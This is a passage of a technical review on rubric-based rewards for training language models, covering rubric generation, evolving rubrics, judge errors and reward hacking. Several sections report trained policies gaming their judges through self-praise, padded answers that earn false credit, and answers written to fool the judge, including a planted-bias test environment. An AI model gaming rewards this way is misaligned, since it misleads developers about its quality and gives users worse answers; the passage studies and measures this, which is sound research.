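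So when Rubric-RM is trained to judge medical answers, it learns criteria that explain how two reward models rank them. Those reward models were trained on earlier preference data, so people's judgments may indirectly influence the rankings. The rankings can still be useful. On a HealthBench test of choosing between answers, Rubric-RM trained on the science and medical data scored 68.3%, compared with 51.8% for untrained Qwen3-8B.

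A closed model can influence the data even when people supplied the labels. The OpenRubrics filter removes pairs where the judge's choice differs from the label. For example, if a person preferred a short answer and the judge chose the long one, the filter removes that pair. The remaining data therefore contain only human preferences that match the judge's choices. Chen and colleagues filter their data similarly with an open-weight model. Such filtering removes careless labels, but it could also remove labels based on knowledge the model lacks.

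Support Vector Rubrics comes closest to removing the dependence on closed models, because people supply its labels and an open-weight model does the rest. People label tens of thousands of pairs instead of writing rubrics. A developer who can reuse HelpSteer3 gets these labels at little cost, but collecting them could be expensive in a field with no public labels. An oncologist would still have to label pairs of cancer treatment plans, for example, even if labelling a pair takes less time than writing a rubric.

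### How criteria inherit the labels' biases

Suppose labellers tend to choose the longer of two answers, whether or not the extra text is useful. A model comparing the answers may propose the criterion "gives a comprehensive explanation". That criterion predicts the labels well, so it passes the OpenRubrics filter, earns a reward in alternating training and gets a high weight in Support Vector Rubrics. None of these checks can detect the bias, because they all compare the criterion with the same labels. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may reflect biases in the data and models, especially on subjective or culturally sensitive questions.

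Because the criteria are readable, a developer could notice that "comprehensive" appears in half the rubrics, remove it and measure what changes. But the wording can also hide a preference for longer responses, because a general principle about thoroughness sounds more reasonable than "is longer". The OpenRubrics instructions require the model to turn every observed difference into a general principle.

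The weights can also be wrong, even if all the criteria are good. In the original warfarin rubric, Answer A had 15 points and Answer B had 6. Raising the weight for naming an alternative from 4 to 10 would give Answer B 12 points, but Answer A would still win. A preference label for Answer A is therefore consistent with both weights, although they would reward quite different answers in training.

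*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this for conversations that offer emotional support. Its generator is rewarded for ranking the preferred reply higher and must give the most weight to the most prominent kind of support in that reply. This ties the weights to the data, but it assumes the preferred reply has the right priorities. If that reply has three sentences of comfort and one about a suicide hotline, counting sentences or strategies could make comfort seem more important. Someone who knows the field would still need to check the weights for cases like that.

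## Can rubrics improve without labels, and keep up with the model being trained?

To train a rubric generator, a developer needs a way to tell which of two rubrics is better. Preference labels can provide this. Without labels or experts, the developer needs another source, such as a stronger model's assessment of the rubrics or agreement among rubrics the generator has written.

*GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Wang and Blanco (2026) in which a stronger model, the "meta-judge", compares whole rubrics and the generator learns from its preferences. Nobody has to label anything, but the generator learns to write the kind of rubrics the meta-judge ranks highly. If the meta-judge is closed, the method still depends on a closed model, though for ranking criteria rather than writing them.

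The ranking may also be unreliable. When Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash choose between two HealthBench rubrics by reading them, it did worse than guessing. A stronger model might do better, but a developer would still want to test the rubrics on answers.

### Using agreement among rubrics

GenRubric, from August 2026, does test rubrics on answers. The generator writes eight rubrics for one question. A fixed model then writes eight answers, each meant to satisfy one of the rubrics, and judges every answer under all eight. A rubric earns a high reward if the answer written for it also does well under the others:

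reward of rubric i = average over all rubrics j of (points answer i earns under rubric j ÷ sum of rubric j's positive weights)

Suppose there are three rubrics for the warfarin question. Rubric 1 gives 10 points for stating the bleeding risk, 5 for a referral and 5 for an alternative. Rubric 2 replaces the criterion for an alternative with one for warning that some cold remedies contain ibuprofen. Rubric 3 gives 5 points for a reassuring tone and 5 for staying under 50 words.

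| Answer written for | Under Rubric 1 | Under Rubric 2 | Under Rubric 3 | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rubric 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Rubric 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Rubric 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Rubric 3 scores lowest because its short, reassuring answer refers the man to a pharmacist but never mentions bleeding. Training would make rubrics like it less likely.

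The generator gets smaller rewards for rubrics that spread out the answers' scores and for criteria that only some answers meet. It gets a penalty when two criteria in a rubric receive the same verdict on every answer. Each criterion has its own reward, so the generator can learn that one criterion was useless even if the rest of the rubric was good.

This takes a lot of judging. Scoring eight answers under eight rubrics, with 15 criteria per rubric, requires 960 verdicts for each question. The judging is needed only during training, and afterwards the generator writes a rubric for a new question in one pass.

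#### How well the trained generator did

Chen, Li and colleagues tested the generator on 700 questions with expert rubrics in medicine, finance, law and research. Eight models had answered each question. The open-weight Qwen3.5-27B judged the answers with the generated rubric and the expert one, and the researchers compared the two rankings:

| Rubric generator | Spearman correlation with expert ranking | Correct top answer | Average length of rubric in tokens |
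| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenRubric, 14B | 0.457 | 36.3% | 1,266 |
| GenRubric, 8B | 0.453 | 37.6% | 1,253 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.434 | 21.8% | 647 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.406 | 13.9% | 511 |
| Rubric-RM, 8B | 0.261 | 6.0% | 188 |
| Rubric-ARM, 8B | 0.244 | 3.7% | 144 |

Matching GPT-5.2 at this task is a good result for an 8-billion-parameter model, but the second column exaggerates its lead. Picking one of eight answers at random would be right at least 12.5% of the time. Rubric-ARM scores only 3.7% because the measure counts a tie for first place as wrong unless all the tied answers are also top answers under the expert rubric. Short rubrics produce many ties because they have few possible totals. The correlation penalizes ties less, and on that measure the 8B model leads GPT-5.2 by only 0.018.

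The rubrics' length is probably a result of the reward. An answer written to satisfy more criteria is more likely to score well under other rubrics, so adding criteria tends to increase the generator's reward.

Before reinforcement learning, the generator learned to imitate about 207,000 examples. Most came from RubricHub, the dataset by Li and colleagues, which closed models helped write. For the 8B model, imitation raised the correlation from 0.169 to 0.324, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.452. Without the imitation stage, reinforcement learning raised it to 0.281. Training on agreement among rubrics therefore helps by itself, but more than half of the full improvement came from imitation.

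The 14B model gained less without imitation. Its correlation rose from 0.160 to 0.256, but the share of answer pairs it ordered correctly fell from 41.5% to 39.3%.

The generator also worked in professional fields absent from its training, where the 14B model's correlation was 0.331, compared with 0.193 for GPT-5.2. However, each question had only three answers to rank, so the result for any one question is very coarse.

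#### When all the rubrics miss the same thing

Suppose Rubric 2 in the warfarin example had been a copy of Rubric 3. The answer written for Rubric 1 would then score 1.00, 0.50 and 0.50, for a reward of 0.67. The short, reassuring answers would score 0.25, 1.00 and 1.00, for a reward of 0.75. Training would now favor the rubrics that ignore the bleeding risk, because there are more of them.

Rewarding agreement also does little for a criterion that only one rubric contains, even though an expert's rarest knowledge is often the most valuable part of a rubric. Suppose one rubric in eight includes the warning about cold remedies. Its own answer gets full marks under that rubric with or without the warning, and the other seven rubrics give no points for it. The criterion doesn't change the main reward, so only the small bonuses for separating answers favor keeping it.

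Zhang and colleagues found that sampling more rubrics didn't help on RubricBench. But GenRubric also changes the generator's parameters, and training with the main reward alone raised the correlation from 0.324 to 0.438. Training probably helped because the generator could already produce many of the missing requirements but included them only some of the time. Training can make it include them reliably, but it can't teach the generator a drug interaction that neither it nor the fixed model has learned.

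### Why a fixed rubric wears out

Even a good rubric becomes less useful during training, because GRPO can't learn from a criterion on which all the answers in a group get the same verdict. If the policy meets a criterion with probability p, and its answers are independent, the chance of mixed verdicts in a group of eight is:

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

The chance is 99% when p is 0.5, 57% when p is 0.9 and 8% when p is 0.99. Once the policy almost always meets each criterion, it can learn almost nothing from the rubric, even if its answers still have faults that the rubric doesn't mention.

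Training can also produce faults that nobody foresaw. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of self-praise, where a policy learns to write that its advice is the most relevant and the judge accepts the claim. Its other example is a chemistry question about testing for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same score as one that adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

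Experts could fix such gaps if they had time. The study's training set had 3,364 prompts, each used three times. The Hyperscribe clinicians took 17.7 minutes per rubric. At that pace, revising each rubric every time its prompt came up would take almost 3,000 hours, and the training run would have to wait for each revision.

### Comparing new answers with old ones

OnlineRubrics, the method in that study, uses a model to make these revisions. For each prompt, the current policy writes eight answers and an earlier version writes eight more. OpenAI's o3-mini compares them in pairs, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns these into weighted criteria. Merging duplicates leaves about eight new criteria. GPT-4.1 mini then scores the answers on both the original and new criteria. The next time the prompt comes up, the process starts again from the original rubric.

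The researchers justify this with a bound on how far training can go wrong. They assume that the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria, of which the rubric contains only some. The difference between the ideal update and the actual one is then at most:

G × total weight of the missing criteria

Here G measures the typical size of the policy's gradient, the direction in which training changes the parameters. Adding a missing criterion makes the bound smaller. But the argument depends on every criterion in the rubric belonging on the true list. If o3-mini adds a bad one, training moves in the wrong direction, which the bound doesn't account for. Since o3-mini decides which side of each difference deserves points, the method relies on that model's judgement much as Wang and Blanco's relies on the meta-judge.

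In 2025, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several kinds of rubric. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored its answers to new questions against human-written criteria. They also used AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares the model's answers with another model's:

| Rubrics in training | General questions | Expert questions | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
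| None (before training) | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed, by o3-mini | 58.8 | 37.1 | 39.5% | 28.2% |
| Fixed, by people | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| By people, plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| By people, plus OnlineRubrics | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The AlpacaEval columns show results for the models trained on general questions. The OnlineRubrics row uses the policy from the previous step for comparison, but using the original model instead gave similar results.

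On both sets of new questions, OnlineRubrics scored a little over two points higher than fixed human rubrics. Human rubrics had scored about two points higher than o3-mini's. Adding new criteria during training therefore helped roughly as much as having people, rather than o3-mini, write the original rubrics.

OnlineRubrics doesn't show that automatically generated criteria can replace people, because every run started from human rubrics, with about 49,000 criteria in the training set. The method can also start from synthetic rubrics, but the reported comparisons don't include such a run.

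Most of the AlpacaEval gain seems to come from longer answers. OnlineRubrics had a win rate 8.6 points higher than fixed human rubrics, but only 2.4 points higher after adjusting for length. Writing criteria by comparing pairs of answers was also only slightly better than writing them from single answers, by 0.3 points on general questions and 0.6 on expert ones. So the results support adding criteria during training more clearly than any particular way of finding them.

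### Keeping the criteria that separate answers

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) carry new criteria over from one training step to the next. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for information and write research reports. About 4,000 of the 9,000 prompts came from Gunjal and colleagues and already had machine-written rubrics, which they reused. For the rest, GPT-4.1 wrote a starting rubric from web search results before training. These starting criteria stay in use throughout training.

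At each step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's answers to a question and everything the policy found in its searches, then writes two kinds of criteria. Positive criteria reward strengths or relevant facts that the rubric doesn't yet cover. Negative criteria penalize faults, such as copying sources word for word to get a better citation score.

Unlike agreement among rubrics, this can bring in new knowledge. If one search in eight finds an important study, the rubric can start rewarding answers that mention it. But a search can also find a bad source, and the rubric may then reward a mistake.

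The rubrics would soon become very long if the method never removed old criteria. GPT-4.1 mini scores all the answers, and the method drops any added criterion on which every answer gets the same score. It ranks the rest by standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary, and keeps a fixed number of those with the highest values. With yes-or-no verdicts on eight answers, the standard deviation is 0.50 for a criterion that four answers meet, 0.33 for one that a single answer meets and 0 for one that all eight meet.

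This method keeps the criteria GRPO can learn the most from, which aren't necessarily the most important. If one report in eight recommends a dangerous dose, four in eight use a summary table, and there is room for only one more criterion, the method keeps the one about tables. It also drops a criterion against copying once the policy has stopped copying, so GPT-4.1 has to detect the problem again if it returns.

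Reinforcement learning raised the small open-weight model's average on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. OpenAI's Deep Research averaged 64.9, although two of its four scores came from samples of 100 questions and another came from figures published by the benchmark's creators.

The 11.7-point gain is weaker evidence for changing the rubrics because it covers the whole reinforcement learning stage, which also included separate rewards for format, searching and citations. The largest gain, from 72.3 to 88.3, was on a test of scientific literature reviews that scores citations directly.

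### Training the generator and the policy together

In OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu, the criteria change but the model that writes them doesn't learn. EvoLM, a method from 2026, trains this rubric generator along with the policy. As Shan and Shao explain, it builds preference pairs from the policy's own answers, and a frozen judge scores both answers with the generated rubric. The generator's training signal is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. For example, a rubric that gives the preferred answer 0.70 and the other 0.45 has a margin of 0.25, while one that gives them 0.60 and 0.58 has a margin of 0.02. The improved rubrics then guide the policy, and its new answers are used to build new pairs.

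The judge is frozen, so a larger margin can only come from the rubric or the answers. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, also trained the judge in Rubric-ARM.

However, the margin is only useful if the pairs are in the right order, because the rubrics can inherit any bias in the pairs, just as they can from labelled pairs. Shan and Shao compare EvoLM to Bayesian updating, which revises beliefs as observations arrive. In EvoLM, the observations are pairs of answers from the policy that the rubrics are training, so they aren't independent evidence about what people want.

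*EvoRubric*, from Alibaba, also changes rubrics as the policy trains. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) report better results than with fixed rubrics in medicine, writing and science. When they started from expert rubrics, the system found further criteria that distinguished between answers, and did better than with the expert rubrics alone. Like the OnlineRubrics result, this is evidence for adding to experts' work rather than doing without it.

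#### Drift

When the rubric and the policy change together, the reward no longer measures progress. An average reward of 0.6 late in training may mean better answers than 0.6 at the start, because the criteria have become harder, or worse answers that suit the new criteria. Shan and Shao warn of feedback loops and of criteria drifting from their original purpose.

For example, suppose a policy happens to use more headings in its better answers. The generator adds a criterion for clear headings, so the policy uses more of them, which makes the generator more likely to reward formatting in the next set of answers. Each step looks reasonable, but after many steps the rubric may reward layout more than content. When Mei and colleagues let a policy keep writing its own rubrics, its reward rose while its benchmark scores collapsed.

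A fixed test can reveal this. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues tested their models ten times in each pass through the data, always with the same human-written criteria and the same questions, which were not used in training. The new criteria could affect training but not the test, so easier criteria couldn't explain a rise in the test score.

It also helps to test one part of the system while keeping the other fixed. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) compares a trained generator with untrained Qwen3-8B, using the same frozen judge for both. Each generator sees the question and the candidate answers in no particular order, without the label for the better one. This comparison shows what the generator has learned, but not whether the frozen judge has its own blind spots. The study also used GPT-4.1 to compare the quality of the two generators' rubrics, so part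 of the evaluation relied on a closed model.

### How independent are these methods?

Chen, Han and colleagues describe rubrics that models generate and develop themselves, in contrast to standards imposed from outside. The methods here are less independent than that:

| Method | What decides which criteria are good | What still comes from outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GenRubric | Agreement among the generator's rubrics | RubricHub examples, a fixed model that writes and judges answers, benchmark questions |
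| Wang and Blanco | A strong model's preferences | The strong model |
| OnlineRubrics | o3-mini's comparisons of answers | Human starting rubrics, o3-mini, GPT-4.1 mini |
| DR Tulu | Variation in the answers' scores | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, web sources, 16,000 examples from GPT-5 |
| EvoLM | The margin between two answers | A frozen judge |

Developers could probably replace several of these parts with open-weight models. For example, an open-weight model could replace o3-mini in OnlineRubrics, although the new criteria might be worse. GenRubric may already run without a closed model after the imitation stage, but Chen, Li and colleagues don't name the fixed model they used in training.

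Its questions also depend on earlier human work. Chen, Li and colleagues took them from six public datasets, including HealthBench and PRBench, and deleted the answers, rubrics and labels. They kept the test questions out of training, so the test was fair, but people had already decided which questions were worth asking. In a new field, a developer would have to collect realistic questions first.

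The human-written test is the hardest part to replace. GenRubric's training used no expert rubrics, but the researchers needed 700 of them to show that its rubrics had improved. A developer in a field with no expert rubrics could run the same training and see the reward rise, but couldn't tell whether the rise came from better rubrics or a shared mistake. Checking needs far fewer rubrics than training, though, and at the Hyperscribe clinicians' pace, experts could write 200 in about 59 hours.

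## Does a higher rubric score mean a better answer?

A policy can raise its rubric score without writing better answers. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. Having expert rubrics to check against doesn't rule this out, because the developer is still measuring answers with rubrics.

With rubrics, this can happen in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. For example, an answer to the warfarin question might only say to "be careful with painkillers", and the judge might still mark "states the bleeding risk" as met. The rubric may also leave out something that matters. Suppose an answer states the bleeding risk, refers the man to a pharmacist and names an alternative with its limits, but then adds that ibuprofen is safe if he takes it with food. It scores 19 out of 19, and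 even a perfect judge couldn't deduct points for the dangerous advice about ibuprofen.

### When the judge gives false credit

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested for both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on the same medical and science prompts that Rezaei and colleagues used for self-distillation. They did two training runs in each field, changing only the judge. One run used GPT-4o mini, a cheap closed model, and the other used the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, which they describe as much more expensive to run.

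A panel of three frontier models that took no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then scored the same answers against the same rubrics. Any difference between the panel's scores and the training judge's therefore had to come from the judging.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share of that credit all three panel models rejected. For example, if the newly credited criteria are worth 50 points and all three models reject criteria worth 20, the rate of false credit is 40%.

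| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | New credit that the panel rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The 83% agreement covers only answers from a model that hadn't yet trained against the judge. By the end of training, the panel rejected about two thirds of the new credit GPT-4o mini gave to medical answers. The rejection rate may have risen partly because real improvements ran out, which would make the judge's ordinary mistakes a larger share of the new credit. But the answers also got worse by the panel's marks. Their medical score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 at step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o mini's scores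 kept rising.

The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria and GPT-4.1 was the judge. The policy trained with GPT-4o mini as grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score. False credit from GPT-4o mini also rose by about 25 points in medical runs with larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

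The panel isn't a perfect standard either. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with labels from medical and science experts, and the panel members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, so some of the credit that the panel rejected may have been deserved. GPT-4o mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. A difference of only four to six points on ordinary answers accompanied a much larger difference in training.

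The researchers also had GPT-5.4 explain why each of 53,447 false credits had occurred, and grouped the explanations into three types:

- **Partial credit (36%).** The criterion has several parts and the answer meets only some. For example, the judge might credit "names a usual alternative with its limits" when the answer gives no limits.
- **Reading between the lines (35%).** The answer never makes the required statement, but the judge infers it.
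- **Loose matching (29%).** The answer covers the right topic or a related idea, but not the specific claim.

GPT-4o mini gave about seven times as much false credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but the types of false credit occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting criteria that have several parts might therefore help with both judges, though it would require more verdicts.

#### Knowing when to stop

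Checking every 25 steps with three frontier models is expensive and brings back the dependence on closed models. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. At each checkpoint, the policy writes answers with the rubric in view. The researchers then compare how likely the policy is to write those same words with the rubric and from the prompt alone. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it can already write with it.

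In all four runs, this signal correlated closely with the panel's scores (0.91 to 0.97). With GPT-4o mini as judge, the signal stopped improving in the middle of training, within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. A developer watching the signal could have stopped training there, but one watching only GPT-4o mini's own scores would have had no reason to. However, the signal only measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

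### When the judge is accurate but the answer is worse

To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The three frontier models judged each pair twice, with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

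In the comparison without a rubric, the judges graded each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training made answers more complete but worse in every other respect. Overall scores, as graded by GPT-5.4, fell less when training used a better judge. The medical score fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o mini as the training judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. The science score fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

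The 78.4% is probably too high, though. No people compared the answers, and the instructions favored the original model's shorter ones. The judges had to pay special attention to factual correctness and rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They also had to grade correctness by the number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more, so a longer answer loses points even if the same share of its claims is wrong.

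As answers met more of the criteria for including content, they made more false claims. This seems to be mostly because they made more claims overall, since the share that were false barely changed. Even so, a patient would probably prefer a short answer with one mistake to a long one with three. Model judges tend to favor long answers, so their usual bias is unlikely to explain a preference for short ones.

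#### Why longer answers won

Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort 12,956 criteria from these rubrics by what the judge must check. About 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that require the answer to contain something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or particular formatting. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the answer to be correct or to avoid something.

A policy can meet content criteria by adding text. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of content criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, probably because the policy can add the same advice to see a doctor to almost any answer.

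This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric author can list the facts a good answer about warfarin should contain, but not every false or irrelevant statement an answer might add. Still, the evidence that the imbalance caused the decline is only correlational. Training again with more weight on correctness and avoidance would test this, but the study didn't do so.

### Are synthetic rubrics to blame?

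The training rubrics came from RubricHub, so they were written by models. RubricHub's hardening step may have made the imbalance worse, because criteria drawn from the best answers are likely to add more things that an answer should include.

However, the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench have a similar imbalance, with 76.1% of the weight on content and 22.5% on correctness and avoidance. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench with the model trained on RubricHub. Excluding ties, judges with the physicians' rubrics preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model on 57%. The overall grade fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the RubricHub prompts.

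The physicians' rubrics therefore matched the judges' overall impressions better, but still rewarded a model that those judges considered slightly worse. The prompts also differed, so the rubrics may not explain the whole difference. The study did not train a policy on the physicians' rubrics. A policy trained on them might find gaps in them that training on RubricHub gave no incentive to find.

In the OnlineRubrics experiments, training on fixed rubrics written by people raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval by 16 points, but the gain disappeared after adjusting for length. So training on human rubrics can also produce longer answers that a judge without a rubric doesn't prefer once length is accounted for. The problem seems to affect rubrics in general, though it may be worse with synthetic ones.

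This makes HealthBench scores harder to interpret. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the trained model's HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31 even though judges without a rubric gave it a lower overall grade. The gains reported for RubricHub, Rubricon and the method by Gunjal and colleagues are also largely on HealthBench, and some of them may come from fuller answers that a reader wouldn't prefer.

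Machine-written pitfalls, which are criteria for faults, made no difference in the tests by Gunjal and colleagues, so adding them may not fix the problem. The deliberately bad answers in RubricArmor could expose some omissions, such as the missing penalty for false claims. A developer could also compare answers without a rubric as a second test, ideally with people judging a small sample.

### Is a cheaper judge safe?

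Judging accounts for most of the cost of rubric training, so a small judge on the developer's own machines would save more than a cheaper generator. Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics make small judges good enough. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with four different judges, which gave each answer a single grade either with the rubric or without it. These are the trained policies' scores:

| Training judge | Without the rubric | With the rubric | Gain in points |
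| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 22.0% | 26.7% | 4.7 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 24.9% | 25.0% | 0.1 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 25.4% | 26.2% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.3% | 27.9% | 2.6 |

The rubric helped most with the smallest judge, raising the policy's score by 4.7 points. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubrics make results more consistent across judges, but the evidence is weak. Scores differed across judges by up to 2.9 points with the rubric and 3.4 without it, and the rubric barely raised the score with the 14B judge.

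Rubrics also improved judges' accuracy on about 3,000 pairs of HealthBench answers, at every judge size and again most for small judges. A clinician had approved one answer in each pair, and the other had been deliberately made worse using OpenAI's o3, for example by removing a safety warning.

Neither test rules out reward hacking. The trained policies were scored by GPT-4o mini, which Mahmoud and colleagues found too generous, so it would probably give some of the same false credit in the final test as in training. The other test used pairs of answers that nobody had optimized to fool the judges. A rubric may therefore help a small judge with ordinary answers and still leave mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit.

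#### Planting a bias in the judge

It is hard to study those mistakes in a real judge, because nobody knows all its biases or the true quality of each answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this with CHERRL, a test environment in which they add a known bias to the reward:

reward = score from an ordinary judge + 0.5 × bonus

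The bonus is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. If the feature is self-praise, an answer that scores 0.6 and praises itself gets a total reward of 1.1, while a better answer that scores 0.8 without self-praise gets 0.8. The researchers track both parts of the reward, so they can see when the policy starts gaining reward from the bonus instead of from better answers.

One study trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following prompts and on HealthBench, testing four biases in separate runs. The biases favored particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The policy didn't learn to exploit the bias toward blessings on instruction-following prompts or the bias toward a fixed format on HealthBench, perhaps because it rarely produced them there by chance.

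Training with a planted bias often lowered scores substantially. The HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after training without a planted bias, but fell to 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. On instruction following, ordinary training raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while the three hacked runs ended between 23.7 and 27.3.

Some of this damage did not show up on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, where a model judges general chat answers. The self-praising model trained on instruction following scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bias. The Arena-Hard judge may also give higher scores to that style.

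Hacking also took a long time to appear in some runs. On the instruction-following prompts, it began around step 116 for the favored words, step 301 for the format and step 478 for self-praise. Gunjal and colleagues trained for 300 steps. Steps in different studies aren't directly comparable, but a short run without visible hacking doesn't show that the judge is safe for a longer one.

Wang and colleagues explain the timing by how often each feature occurs in good answers early in training. The favored words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, so ordinary training reinforced them and the policy soon learned to exploit the bonus. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so the policy took longer to learn to use it. If this holds for real judges, the first biases to cause trouble may be those that look most like quality, such as a preference for thoroughness. But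 the pattern comes from only six runs.

The planted bias is also probably stronger than most real biases. A bonus of 0.5 is very large in a study that counts an ordinary score above 0.5 as success. CHERRL is therefore more useful for studying how hacking develops than for estimating how often it happens with an ordinary judge.

#### When the criterion is reversed

A small judge may not follow the criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (September 2026), Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues had a model reverse the meaning of a criterion for each of 1,000 HealthBench conversations, while the answer stayed the same. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, should then have reversed its verdict, but it did so for only 16.8% of answers by Gemma, a small Google model, and 32.2% of answers by Meta's Llama.

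In most of the other cases, the judge said "not met" for both the original criterion and the reversed one. This may sometimes have been correct. For example, if the model reversed "states the bleeding risk" to "states that there is no bleeding risk", an answer that never mentions bleeding would fail both. The researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand, but an answer can fail two criteria even when they have opposite meanings.

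A second experiment avoids much of this problem by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the answer. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one answer to meet it and one to violate it:

| Verdicts on the two answers | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Both correct | 37.7% |
| Both wrong | 17.8% |
| "Met" for both | 21.7% |
| "Not met" for both | 22.7% |

A judge that flipped a coin for each verdict would get both right 25% of the time, so 37.7% is poor. Mistral-7B, the small model that wrote the answers, may not always have produced what the researchers asked for, despite a manual check.

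Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone, without the answer. It was 83% to 90% accurate, which they present as a sign that a criterion's wording influences the verdict. But some criteria are harder to meet than others, so a classifier could learn that most answers fail long, demanding criteria even if the judge applied every criterion perfectly. The experiments with changed criteria and answers are better evidence of that influence.

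All of these verdicts came from one small model from 2024, so the study is weak evidence about judges in general. In the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, a judge of the same size and apparently the same family produced a policy almost as good as the one GPT-4o mini produced. The study is still a reason not to trust a 7B judge on the basis of that result. GRPO may average out a small judge's random errors over thousands of answers, but it can't average out a consistent bias.

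### Letting a program check what it can

A program can't become biased toward long answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* presents RLR3, a method that uses programs to check as many criteria as possible. Suppose the task is to read a train's departure time from a photograph, and the criterion is that the answer gives 14:30. A model extracts the time stated in the answer, and a program compares it with 14:30. The model isn't given the photograph or the correct time, so it can't supply the right value when the answer doesn't give one. A model still judges the criteria that need interpretation.

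RLR3 also limits how far extra content can make up for a serious mistake. It divides criteria into essential and additional ones, and an answer gets no reward if it fails any essential criterion or exceeds the maximum length. These rules might reduce the padding that Mahmoud and colleagues saw, although the study didn't test this.

RLR3, from researchers at Huawei, trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open-weight model that reads images, on three collections of image questions. The model's average over 15 benchmarks rose from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 when training checked only the final answer. Adding rubrics to the final-answer check therefore raised scores, but it is unclear whether programs did better than a judge would have, because no training run used a judge for every criterion.

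A separate test on 1,000 deliberately bad answers does compare the two. The figures show how often the system gave credit that an answer didn't deserve:

| Kind of bad answer | With programs | Judge only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Written to fool the judge | 18.0% | 21.2% |

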